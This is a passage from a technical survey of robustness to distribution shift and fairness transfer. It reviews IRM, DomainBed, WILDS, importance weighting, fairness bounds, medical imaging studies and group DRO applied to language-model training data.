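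For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on almost all of the training data and makes the same predictions as ERM elsewhere. This adds little to IRM's penalty because the predictor matches ERM on so few training examples. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input, and if the unstable correlations reverse there, it is almost always wrong. Similar results hold for related methods, including penalties on the variance of losses. The proof shows that the objective permits such a predictor but does not show that training will find one, so experiments are still needed.

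### DomainBed

By 2020, dozens of papers had reported progress on domain generalization, but they used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed benchmark to compare the methods under equal conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expected models that ignore spurious correlations to lead to "fairer, safer, and more reliable" systems, which is close to the practical reading of the claim.

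In the 2021 version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 algorithms on seven image data sets. Each set has several environments, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others with 20 random combinations of settings per algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

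A developer has no validation data from an unseen environment, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. They tried three rules. The first picks the settings that do best on held-out data from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted ones. The third uses data from the test environment, which a developer would not have, so they include it only for reference. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

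| Data used for choosing settings | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | Risk extrapolation | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training environments | 66.6 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| Omitted training environments | 63.2 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| The test environment | 68.7 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.2 |

CORAL, which penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of a model's features, had the highest average under every rule. It beat ERM by 1.8 points with omitted environments, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write in summary that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

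Group DRO scored below ERM under all three rules. In the first row, more than half of the gap comes from one data set, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.3% and ERM 40.9%. This may be because group DRO concentrates on the picture style with the highest loss, even if the test pictures look nothing like that style.

On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM depended almost entirely on how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the hyperparameters. When they used data from the test environment, which a real developer wouldn't have, IRM's accuracy averaged 67.7% and ERM's 57.8%. When they used held-out data from the training environments, the averages were 52.0% and 51.5%.

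The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five more realistic data sets by 3.7 points.

### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of their data sets were realistic, since a developer who needed to classify cartoons would collect cartoons. Koh and colleagues built WILDS from shifts that arise in real applications. In the table, "mix" means that the test measures performance on the worst-served groups. The tests use different measures, but a higher score is always better.

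| Task | What changes | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals | New cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| Detecting tumours | New hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| Classifying cell images | New laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 | 8.2 |
| Predicting molecular activity | New molecular structures | 27.2 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| Finding wheat heads | New places and times | 51.2 | 47.9 | – |
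| Detecting toxic comments | Mix of demographic groups | 56.0 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Classifying land use | New years and mix of regions | 32.3 | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| Mapping wealth | New countries and mix of urban and rural areas | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Rating product reviews | New users and mix of users | 53.8 | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| Completing code | New code repositories and mix of code elements | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |

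Group DRO beat ERM only on toxic comments, the one task in which every test group also appears in training. It scored lower on the other nine, although several of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. IRM's gain on toxic comments is weak evidence that invariance helps, because Koh and colleagues' implementation also trained the model on more examples from minority groups.

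The tumour task is a real version of the hospital example. ERM correctly classified 93.2% of new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% of slides from the new hospital. Group DRO, which minimizes the highest loss among the training hospitals, did not close the gap.

Distribution shift can also widen gaps between groups. In the land-use task, the gap between regions appeared only on images taken after the training years. A developer who checked for regional gaps on images from the training years would have missed it. For product reviews, however, the gap between users was about the same whether or not the users were new.

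Koh and colleagues included only data sets on which ERM's performance dropped considerably, so WILDS doesn't show how often real shifts cause harm. One data set they left out covers pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models that predicted who had a weapon performed very differently across racial groups and locations. They did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the data, and training specifically on these groups did not help. Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing had made the records for some groups noisier. If so, DRO can't correct the gap by giving those groups more weight.

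Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that balancing the data helped with spurious correlations and rare classes but not with attributes absent from training.

### Pretraining and the fairness of the tests

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that their negative result holds only for the conditions they tested. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that those conditions leaked information about the test environments. DomainBed's larger networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many of the test environments also consist of photographs.

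Yu and colleagues compared retraining the whole network with retraining only its last layer, which relies more on what the network learned from ImageNet. In tests on the ordinary photographs in Office-Home, a dataset of objects pictured in several styles, retraining only the last layer gave 79.7% accuracy and retraining the whole network gave 75.7%. On the sketches in another dataset, retraining only the last layer gave 45.9% and retraining the whole network gave 77.1%. When the test images resembled ImageNet, then, the training environments contributed little, and a method could score well by preserving what the network had learned from ImageNet.

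They reran ten methods with networks trained on ImageNet's images without the labels, which removed this pattern. On the two data sets with enough environments, they also tested each model on two new environments instead of one, because settings are harder to tailor to several tests. The table compares the new average accuracies, in percent, with the old results.

| Network and pretraining | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | SWAD |
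|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 69.6 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, without labels | 65.7 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| Vision transformer, without labels | 71.8 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 73.8 |

The changes brought group DRO closer to ERM but not above it. SWAD ranked first each time, with a lead of 2.0 to 3.3 points, so a method can beat ERM on these tasks. But SWAD looks for solutions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, an aim unrelated to protecting the worst group.

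Under the new protocol, ERM gained even more from a stronger starting model, scoring 6.1 points higher with the vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, than with ResNet-50. Pretraining may help partly because an environment missing from the developer's own data may resemble something in the pretraining data. Such a resemblance is less likely in medicine, where, as Yu and colleagues note, privacy and cost make varied data hard to collect.

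### When familiar accuracy predicts new accuracy

The success of better networks fits the finding in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) that, across many models, accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data. The correlation held for variants of two standard image collections and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS, regardless of the type of network, its settings, the amount of data or the length of training.

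Suppose accuracy in a new environment is 0.9 times accuracy on familiar data, minus 10 points. A model that improves from 80% to 90% on familiar data then improves from 62% to 71% in the new environment. Developers can therefore raise accuracy in the new environment through ordinary improvements, and a robustness method helps further only if its models score higher there than this linear relationship predicts. The better model may still be unsafe to use, because its accuracy is 19 points lower in the new environment.

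Miller and colleagues found the correlation to be weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for the tumour slides in WILDS. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can make it negative, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on new data, under certain conditions on the noise and nuisance features.

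On Colored MNIST, which has randomly flipped labels, ERM was more accurate than IRM in the training environments but far less accurate in the test environment. Choosing between them using held-out data from the training environments would therefore favour the wrong model. Developers need some idea of what will change before they can rely on accuracy measured in the training environments.

### Provenance shift in clinical notes

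Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* that a model can make errors even in environments it saw in training if their relation to the label changes. They call this provenance shift. Suppose a developer trains a model to find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals, one of which deliberately selected notes that contain such mentions. The model may learn to treat that hospital's abbreviations as evidence of drug abuse. When the hospital later sends ordinary notes, the model will then overestimate how many mention drug abuse.

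Tan and colleagues tested 18 methods on two sets of clinical notes and one set of online hate speech. In training, 20% of examples from one source and 80% from the other had a positive label, and in the main test they reversed these shares. Worst-group accuracy averaged 57% for both ERM and group DRO and 59% for IRM. Balancing the data to remove the link between source and label worked best, averaging 65% when they discarded examples and 64% when they repeated them. But even balancing reached only 47% for predicting death from clinical notes.

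Group DRO's guarantee covers this shift if the developer treats each combination of source and label as a group, because the reversed data are then a mixture of training groups. If each source is one group, every mixture keeps the 20% and 80% shares within the sources, so the reversed data lie outside the guarantee. Recording only which hospital each note came from may therefore not be enough for the guarantee to apply.

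In these experiments, the size of the shift predicted accuracy after the shift, with a linear fit that explained 86% to 97% of the variation. Accuracy on familiar data was not a reliable predictor. Tan and colleagues recommend testing a model before use by resampling the data to create shifts of different sizes and measuring how quickly performance falls. They created all the shifts in their own tests this way, in one direction and with two sources at a time, so the results don't show how the methods would perform at a hospital that supplied no notes.

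### From known groups to robustness in general

A developer who uses group DRO for fairness often knows that the people the model will serve belong to groups in the training data. A developer preparing a model for a new hospital can't be sure of this and has to assume something about how that hospital will resemble the old ones. The model's performance there depends mostly on whether that assumption holds, and DRO can't supply or test it. Success across known groups is therefore weak evidence of robustness in general, and the benchmarks give little reason to expect that improving the first will improve the second.

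More varied training data can narrow the gap. Each additional hospital adds new mixtures to the set that group DRO covers and can help invariance methods detect unstable patterns. ERM also benefits from the extra data, so the improvement doesn't depend on DRO. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) learned its job in factories. For that robot, more varied data would mean some training in offices, which is possible only if its designers foresee that it will work there.

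## Whether fairness survives a change of population, 2019 to 2026

Moving a model to a new hospital can make it less fair and less accurate, even if it handles each kind of case as well as before.

Suppose a model detects 90% of advanced cases of a disease and 50% of early ones, whatever the patient's age. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 80% of ill patients in each age group have advanced disease, so the model detects 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, of cases in each group. At a second hospital, only 20% of ill older patients have advanced disease, perhaps because the hospital screens them regularly. The detection rate for older patients falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%. If nothing changes for younger patients, the detection rates of the two age groups now differ by 24 percentage points.

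Group DRO offers no protection if its groups are the two age groups, since every mixture of the first hospital's younger and older patients has a detection rate of 82%. If each combination of age and stage is a group, the lowest rate is 50%, and neither age group's rate can fall below that as the mix of stages changes. The gap between the age groups can still reach 40 points.

Which fairness measures carry over to a new population depends on what changes. The table assumes the model stays the same and only one thing changes at a time.

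| What changes | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proportions of the groups | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| How common each label is within a group | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| The mix of cases within a group, as in the example | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| The relation of label to input | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |

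### Reweighting the old data

If the second hospital can supply records without diagnoses, the developer can estimate how common each kind of patient is there and weight the old data to match. This is called importance weighting. For any quantity f, such as a model's loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_i,a_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_i,a_i)}\,f(x_i,a_i,y_i),$$

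where x stands for a patient's features, a for the group and y for the label. The formula is valid under covariate shift, when the relation of label to input stays the same. In the example, if equally many older patients are ill at both hospitals and the features reveal the stage, an advanced case gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and an early case a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The developer can then calculate the 58% before anyone uses the model at the second hospital.

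However, a few patients can dominate the weighted estimate. Among 100 ill older patients in the old data, the 20 early cases carry 80% of the weight, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 31 unweighted patients. If a feature follows a bell curve of the same width in both populations but with slightly different averages, the weights have no upper limit. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of patients missing from the old data.

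In 2019, Coston and colleagues adapted this approach to fairness for cases where group membership is missing from part of the data. Their method chooses weights that also keep the protected groups close to each other, as explained in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff and colleagues, 2022). *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022) combined importance weights with features related to the missing attribute, but this did little better than deleting those features.

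### Choosing features that carry over

A developer may have no data at all from the new population. For this situation, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, use a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables affect which. The developer marks what might change between places and looks for a set of features that meets two conditions:

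- People with the same features have the same chance of each label everywhere.
- The features have the same distribution everywhere among people of the same group and true label. This is the condition for equalized odds. For demographic parity, it must hold among all people of the same group.

The developer then trains on those features alone, with a fairness constraint on the old data. The second condition ensures that a model that is fair in the old population is also fair in the new one. For demographic parity, and for equal true positive rates or equal true negative rates alone, Singh and colleagues prove under technical conditions that the resulting model solves

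$$\min_{f\ \text{fair}}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ P\big(f(X,A)\neq Y\big),$$

where 𝒫 contains every population that meets the two conditions. This is the DRO formula with a fairness requirement added.

Their simulation shows why a developer needs both parts. A model predicts flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature, but some sites measure temperature in a clinic and others ask patients to report it. Dropping temperature kept the model accurate as the sites diverged, but the differences in error rates between adults and children grew. A fairness constraint removed most of those differences with little loss of accuracy. When the sites differed only slightly, however, dropping temperature reduced accuracy unnecessarily.

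Singh and colleagues also predicted acute kidney injury in about 24,000 hospital patients. They reduced the share of women in the training data from 40% to 25% and deleted the results of one blood test from half the records in the test data. With only the features that met their conditions, which ruled out that blood test, the fairness constraint reduced the largest violation of equalized odds by 47% and lowered a measure of predictive performance by 0.8%.

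The method would not work for the two hospitals with different stages of disease. Any feature that reveals the stage violates the second condition, and a model without such features could hardly detect the disease. When no set of features qualifies, the algorithm returns no model.

### An adversary that picks the labels

Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, built a parity criterion into worst-case training. They assume that the developer has labelled data from the old population and unlabelled data from the new one. The adversary therefore can't change who the new people are, but it can choose their labels:

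$$\min_{p}\ \max_{q\,\in\,\Xi\cap\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim P_{\text{new}},\;y\sim q}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,a)\big]+\mu\,D(p,q).$$

The developer picks the predicted probabilities p, and the adversary picks the label probabilities q. D is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates if q were correct. The developer searches for the penalty weight μ that brings D to zero.

The two constraints keep the adversary's labels realistic. Ξ requires the labels to match certain averages in the old data, such as the average income of people who repaid. Γ requires each group in the new population to have a plausible share of positive labels, which Rezaei and colleagues estimate with a version of the model that ignores fairness.

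The solution makes the model's predictions less confident for kinds of people who were rarer in the old population than in the new one. Without the fairness penalty, it multiplies the evidence for a prediction by P<sub>old</sub>/P<sub>new</sub>. If a kind of patient is four times as common in the new population, the evidence is divided by four, which lowers a predicted probability of 88% to 62%. Importance weighting does the opposite, relying heavily on the few examples of that kind in the old data.

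Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on data about reoffending, credit, drug use and heart rhythm, with three sizes of shift for each. The method had the smallest gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 tests. In four of those 10, its error rate was also no higher than that of any other method. On the credit data, the gaps of most other methods grew with the shift. The evidence is limited because the researchers created every shift by biased sampling, and the heart data cover only 452 patients. The results on the drug data were also sensitive to errors in estimating how common each kind of person was.

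### When the group labels are wrong

A model can also turn out unfair because people's recorded groups differ from their real ones. A developer may have guessed people's backgrounds from their postcodes, or survey respondents may have concealed their religion.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, measured the difference between recorded and true groups by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If a lender makes every recorded group's approval rate equal to the overall rate, and the distance between a recorded group and the true group is at most γ, then the true group's approval rate is within γ of the overall rate. When the recorded group is the same size as the true group, γ is at most the share of the true group's members who are recorded in the wrong group.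 If that share is 20%, a model that looks perfectly fair on the recorded groups could have a true group's approval rate 20 percentage points from the overall rate.

Wang and colleagues therefore apply DRO to the fairness constraint instead of the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,\hat P_j)\le\gamma_j}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h(\theta;x,y)]\le 0\ \text{ for every group } j.$$

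Here P̂<sub>j</sub> is the distribution of the people recorded in group j, and the average of h is positive when the model violates the fairness criterion. The adversary can replace up to a share γ<sub>j</sub> of the recorded group with whichever people make the violation worst. So DRO can enforce parity criteria as well as minimax fairness.

Wang and colleagues ran experiments on the Adult income data, requiring equal true positive rates for three racial groups, and on credit card data, requiring equalized odds for three levels of education. They changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. A model trained as if these labels were correct violated the fairness constraints on the true groups more as the noise grew. DRO met those constraints on average at every noise level but made more prediction errors. This extra error comes mostly from not knowing the true groups, since a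 fair model trained on Adult with the true group labels had an error rate of 14.6%, compared with 14.5% for an unconstrained one.

A more precise version needs a small data set with both true and recorded groups to estimate how often members of each group are recorded under each of the others. It also met the constraints and made fewer errors than DRO. Low violations are weak evidence on their own, since a model that predicted a low income for everyone would also have equal true positive rates.

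### How far a gap can move

Before reusing a model, a developer may want to know how unfair it could become. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived upper limits for this. For demographic parity between two groups under covariate shift, the limit is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \Delta_{\text{old}}+\sum_{g}\sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\mathrm{Var}[\omega_g]}.$$

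Δ is the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, and β<sub>g</sub> is group g's acceptance rate in the old population. The weight ω<sub>g</sub> is how many times as common a given kind of person is in the new version of the group as in the old one. Its variance is the chi-squared divergence that Hashimoto and colleagues used to define their uncertainty set. The same square root appears in Hu and colleagues' formula for a classifier's worst-case error. In effect, the limit comes from solving a DRO problem for each group and assuming that the two worst cases move in opposite directions.

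The limit can be loose. For detection rates among the ill older patients in the example, the weights of 0.25 and 4 have a variance of 2.25, so the same calculation gives a limit of √(0.82 × 0.18 × 2.25), or 58 points, on a change that was actually 24 points. The limit is higher because the formula allows for a shift towards only the patients whom the model misses, whereas the actual shift was towards early cases, half of which the model still detects.

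Label shift can change demographic parity but not equalized odds. Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in a group. If the group's share of qualified people falls by 10 points, its acceptance rate falls by 7 points, which is 10% of the 70-point gap between the two rates. A more accurate model has a larger gap, so its acceptance rates change more. Chen and colleagues see this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that transfers to a new population. A lender might instead see it as a reason not to insist on demographic parity when qualifications change.

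They compared their limits with census data on about 1.6 million people, using models that predict who earns more than $50,000. Between US states, the inputs changed most, while between 2014 and 2018, the labels did. The label-shift limit overestimated the change over time but was of the right order of magnitude. Between states, the covariate-shift limit on demographic parity was useful only for some decision thresholds. The limits can't simply be added together when inputs and labels change at once.

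### When fairness improves accuracy

A fairness constraint usually lowers accuracy on data like the training data, but it can raise accuracy after the population changes. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, worked out when this happens if only the proportions of groups change. Let R<sub>maj</sub> and R<sub>min</sub> be the standard model's average losses on the majority and minority, with R<sub>min</sub> the larger, and let R<sub>fair</sub> be the loss on both groups of the best model with equal losses. The constraint reduces overall loss only if the majority's share of the new population is below

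$$\frac{R_{\min}-R_{\text{fair}}}{R_{\min}-R_{\text{maj}}}.$$

Suppose the standard model has error rates of 10% on the majority and 30% on the minority, and the fair model has 18% on both. The fair model has a lower overall error rate when the majority makes up less than (30 − 18)/(30 − 10), or 60%, of the new population. If the majority still makes up 90%, the standard model is better, with an overall error rate of 12%. If the groups are equally large, the standard model's rate rises to 20% and the fair model is better. If the fair model had instead reached equality by raising the majority's error rate to 30%, the threshold would be zero and the fairness constraint would never help.

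Maity and colleagues also prove that if the best model for the new population has equal losses across groups, enforcing equal losses on the old data recovers it, however skewed the groups were. A model with equal losses has the same overall loss for every mix of groups, so the best such model is the same whichever mix the developer trains on. If the constraint instead requires equal losses among people with the same label, a sufficient condition is that each label is equally common in both populations. This condition closely resembles the one under which separation gives risk invariance.

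Maity and colleagues tested equalized odds on the COMPAS reoffending data, with four groups defined by gender and race. When the test data resembled the training data, the fair model was 66.0% accurate and the loosely constrained model was 66.8% accurate. When all four groups were equally common in the test data, the fair model was more accurate, at 65.2% compared with 63.4%. One method therefore improved both fairness and robustness on data about people, but only for a change in group proportions that the researchers had arranged to suit the theorem.

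### When balancing the data fails

Balancing the data can match group DRO on the standard benchmarks, but whether it works depends on what causes what. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied joint balancing, which removes the correlation between the label y and an attribute z:

$$Q(x,y,z)=P(x,y,z)\,\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}.$$

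The core features here are the parts of the input that are causally linked to the label but not to the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing gives the most accurate risk-invariant model under two conditions. In the balanced data, the core features must contain everything useful for predicting the label, and among examples with the same label, they must have the same distribution whatever the attribute. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and apply to shifts in which only the link between label and attribute changes.

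The researchers created four cases, three with handwritten digits and one with product reviews. The table shows accuracy after balancing, in percent, on test data without the unwanted correlations.

| Case | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of an image correlates with its digit | 88.0 | 83.6 | Balancing |
| The text of a review affects whether readers find it helpful | 58.3 | 39.9 | An independence penalty without balancing |
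| Another attribute also correlates with the digit | 64.7 | 55.5 | Methods for several attributes |
| The colour depends on the digit and the attribute together | 67.2 | 0.0 | An independence penalty |

Worst-group accuracy in the first case was 38.0% without balancing. In the last case, the colour itself was still informative about the digit after balancing the label against the attribute, so the model still relied on the colour.

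The reviews show how two reasonable remedies, balancing the data and adding an independence penalty, can interfere with each other. The penalty discourages predictions that differ on average between values of the attribute. Suppose the attribute is the website a review came from, and readers of one site call even mediocre reviews helpful. That site's unhelpful reviews are then especially bad, and its helpful ones are only fairly good. Once balancing gives both sites the same share of helpful reviews, that site's reviews are worse written on average. A penalty that forces equal average predictions would then keep the model from using real differences in quality. On the original data, writing quality could be the same on both sites, and the penalty would not cause this problem.

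On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4% and halved the violation of equalized odds. An independence penalty on the original data almost eliminated the violation but lowered worst-group accuracy to 14.6%, making the model the fairest in the comparison by equalized odds and the worst by the minimax standard. The model must therefore have been about equally inaccurate for men and women with one of the two hair colours.

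### Skin conditions and intensive care

The 2022 study by Schrouff and colleagues tested fairness under a shift that the researchers had not designed. They trained a model to recognize skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from an online dermatology service in two US states. For patients of that service, the model's top-three accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points.

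To find out why, they drew a causal graph and tested each part of it for a direct change between the two places. The Colombian patients were older, for example, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US. To test whether diagnoses had also changed, they weighted the data so that age and sex matched and compared how common each condition was. Three conditions still differed in frequency. The images differed too. Among older women with one type of benign growth, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US. Every part of the graph had changed, so none of the known conditions for fairness to carry over was met.

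Their other test used records from one Boston hospital and a model that predicted which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained the model on general units and tested it on cardiac units, where patients differed in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model went from relatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units to relatively accurate for that age group in the cardiac units.

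Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to equalize the odds between age groups in the general units, where the model was trained. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4 points, and the violation of equalized odds tripled from 0.05 to 0.16. The reversal for the 45-to-64 group may explain part of this, since a correction in favour of a group that already does well widens the gap.

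The tests can detect a change but can't prove that nothing has changed, especially in small samples, and the comparison of photographs per case used only 18 Colombian cases. The tests also depend on the causal graph, which the researchers simplified. They suspect that the main cause of the differences in the intensive care data was the reason for admission, which was not an input to the model.

### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

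Two failures are too few to show how often fairness fails to carry over. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), published in a journal in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The study is separate from *Change is Hard*, the comparison of methods for subpopulation shift.

They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods, including ERM and group DRO. They measured unfairness mainly as the difference between groups in how often a model misses disease. They then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the US, Spain and Vietnam.

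Among Boston patients, ERM models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some models trained with group DRO or domain-adversarial training closed this gap with about the same overall performance. The improvement came with worse results on other measures. When models classified X-rays as free of disease or not, smaller gaps in error rates went with larger gaps in calibration.

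Models that performed better in Boston also performed better at the new sites in all 16 combinations of task and attribute, but fairness in Boston often did not predict fairness at the new sites. The correlation in fairness between Boston and the new sites ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. It was positive but below 0.5 in three combinations and negative in five, where choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to mean choosing a less fair one for the new sites.

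Yang and colleagues trace each change in fairness to changes in the model's performance on the two groups. The gap at the new site equals the old gap plus the difference between those changes. In one case, a model trained on Californian X-rays wrongly labelled ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and the gap grew to 3.2 points. The model was worse for both sexes, so making it more robust could in principle have helped both and narrowed the gap.

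Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model using only Boston data, across 42 combinations of site, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographic group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap. Among training methods, domain-adversarial training, which removes this information, had the smallest average gap at new sites. This supports the practical reading of the claim, because the method comes from research on distribution shift and made models fairer at new sites. But the reported p-value for its advantage over ERM, about 10<sup>−117</sup>, is smaller than a comparison of 42 combinations can produce. The calculation probably counted repeated resamples of the same results as independent evidence.

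Yang and colleagues add that removing demographic information is wrong when it affects the disease, as sex does with breast cancer. They measured gaps at the new sites, so their results don't show whether a model chosen for its worst-group accuracy keeps that advantage.

Later research has also looked beyond the training objective. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) proposes synthetic images whose content developers can control in detail. Such images could supply rare combinations of disease and patient type, but developers would still need to know which combinations the next hospital will see.

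The successes and failures differ mainly in what changed. In the COMPAS test and the coloured digits, researchers changed only how common each combination of group and label was, so a model that treated the groups alike kept its advantage. In Colombia and the cardiac units, the groups themselves had changed. DRO can protect against changes within a group only if its uncertainty set includes them, and a developer who knew enough to include them could often correct for them directly.

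Labelled data from the new site would show whether the model is still fair there, but detecting a small gap takes many patients. If a model misses 20% of cases, 100 ill patients from each group are enough to notice a gap like the one in Colombia. A gap of 3.2 points, like the one between women and men in Boston, would take about 1,250 ill patients from each group to reach twice its standard error.

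## Language models and the failures that AI safety studies, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, researchers applied worst-group training to language models, which are now a major subject of AI safety research. If the safety reading of the claim is right, this work should help with the failures that worry safety researchers, such as a capable system pursuing the wrong goal, although most of it was done for other purposes.

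### Topics as groups

A language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. Researchers often measure its quality by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 32 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that extra training data can worsen a language model's performance. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When the training set was 10% reviews and 90% news, perplexity on reviews rose to 43, because ERM fits common kinds of text at the expense of rare ones.

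Using CVaR to protect the worst-off fraction of sentences made matters worse. Perplexity rose above 80, because the sentences with the highest loss can be garbled ones that resemble no real text. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics automatically and let the adversary change only the proportions of the topics:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q:\ q_z\le p_z/\alpha}\ \sum_z q_z\,\big[L_z(\theta)-H_z\big].$$

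L<sub>z</sub> is the model's average loss on topic z, and H<sub>z</sub> is an estimate of the lowest possible loss on that topic. The adversary picks the proportions q<sub>z</sub>, but each q<sub>z</sub> can be at most p<sub>z</sub>/α, where p<sub>z</sub> is the topic's share of the training data. Suppose α is 0.2 and three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the data. If L<sub>z</sub> − H<sub>z</sub> is largest for the third topic and next largest for the first, the adversary gives the third topic its maximum of 50%, the first topic the other 50% and the second nothing.

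Subtracting H<sub>z</sub> matters because some topics are inherently harder to predict. If a model has a loss of 5.0 on news and 4.0 on reviews, plain DRO concentrates on news. But if the lowest possible losses are 4.9 and 3.0, almost all the room for improvement is on reviews.

With the mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news, this method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ERM. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which the guarantee does not cover because they are not a subpopulation of the training data. When the training data were all Yelp reviews and no protection was needed, the most cautious setting raised perplexity by about 2 points. The gains are in robustness rather than fairness between groups of people, because the groups here are defined by topic, not by author.

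### Choosing the training data

Large language models learn from a mixture of sources such as web pages, books and computer code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the proportions. They first trained a small reference model in the standard way, and then trained a second small model with the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\,\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\text{ref}}\big],$$

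where L<sub>i</sub> is the second model's average loss on source i and L<sub>i</sub><sup>ref</sup> is the reference model's. The weights q rise for sources where the second model lags furthest behind. Xie and colleagues averaged these weights over the training run, discarded the second model, and used ERM to train a model about 30 times larger on data mixed in those proportions.

On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, this raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut biomedical articles from PubMed Central from 11% to 0.5%. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks, such as answering trivia questions, was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the Pile's default proportions. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. Perplexity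 fell on all 22 sources, even those whose share had shrunk. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text and nearly random text both need few examples, which leaves room for text that a model can learn more from.

The model trained with DRO sometimes performed poorly. At one billion parameters, it did worse on all 22 sources than an ERM model trained with the default data proportions, yet an ERM model trained with the proportions DRO found beat the default on 19. The benefit therefore came from a better data mixture and did not require DRO to produce a robust model.

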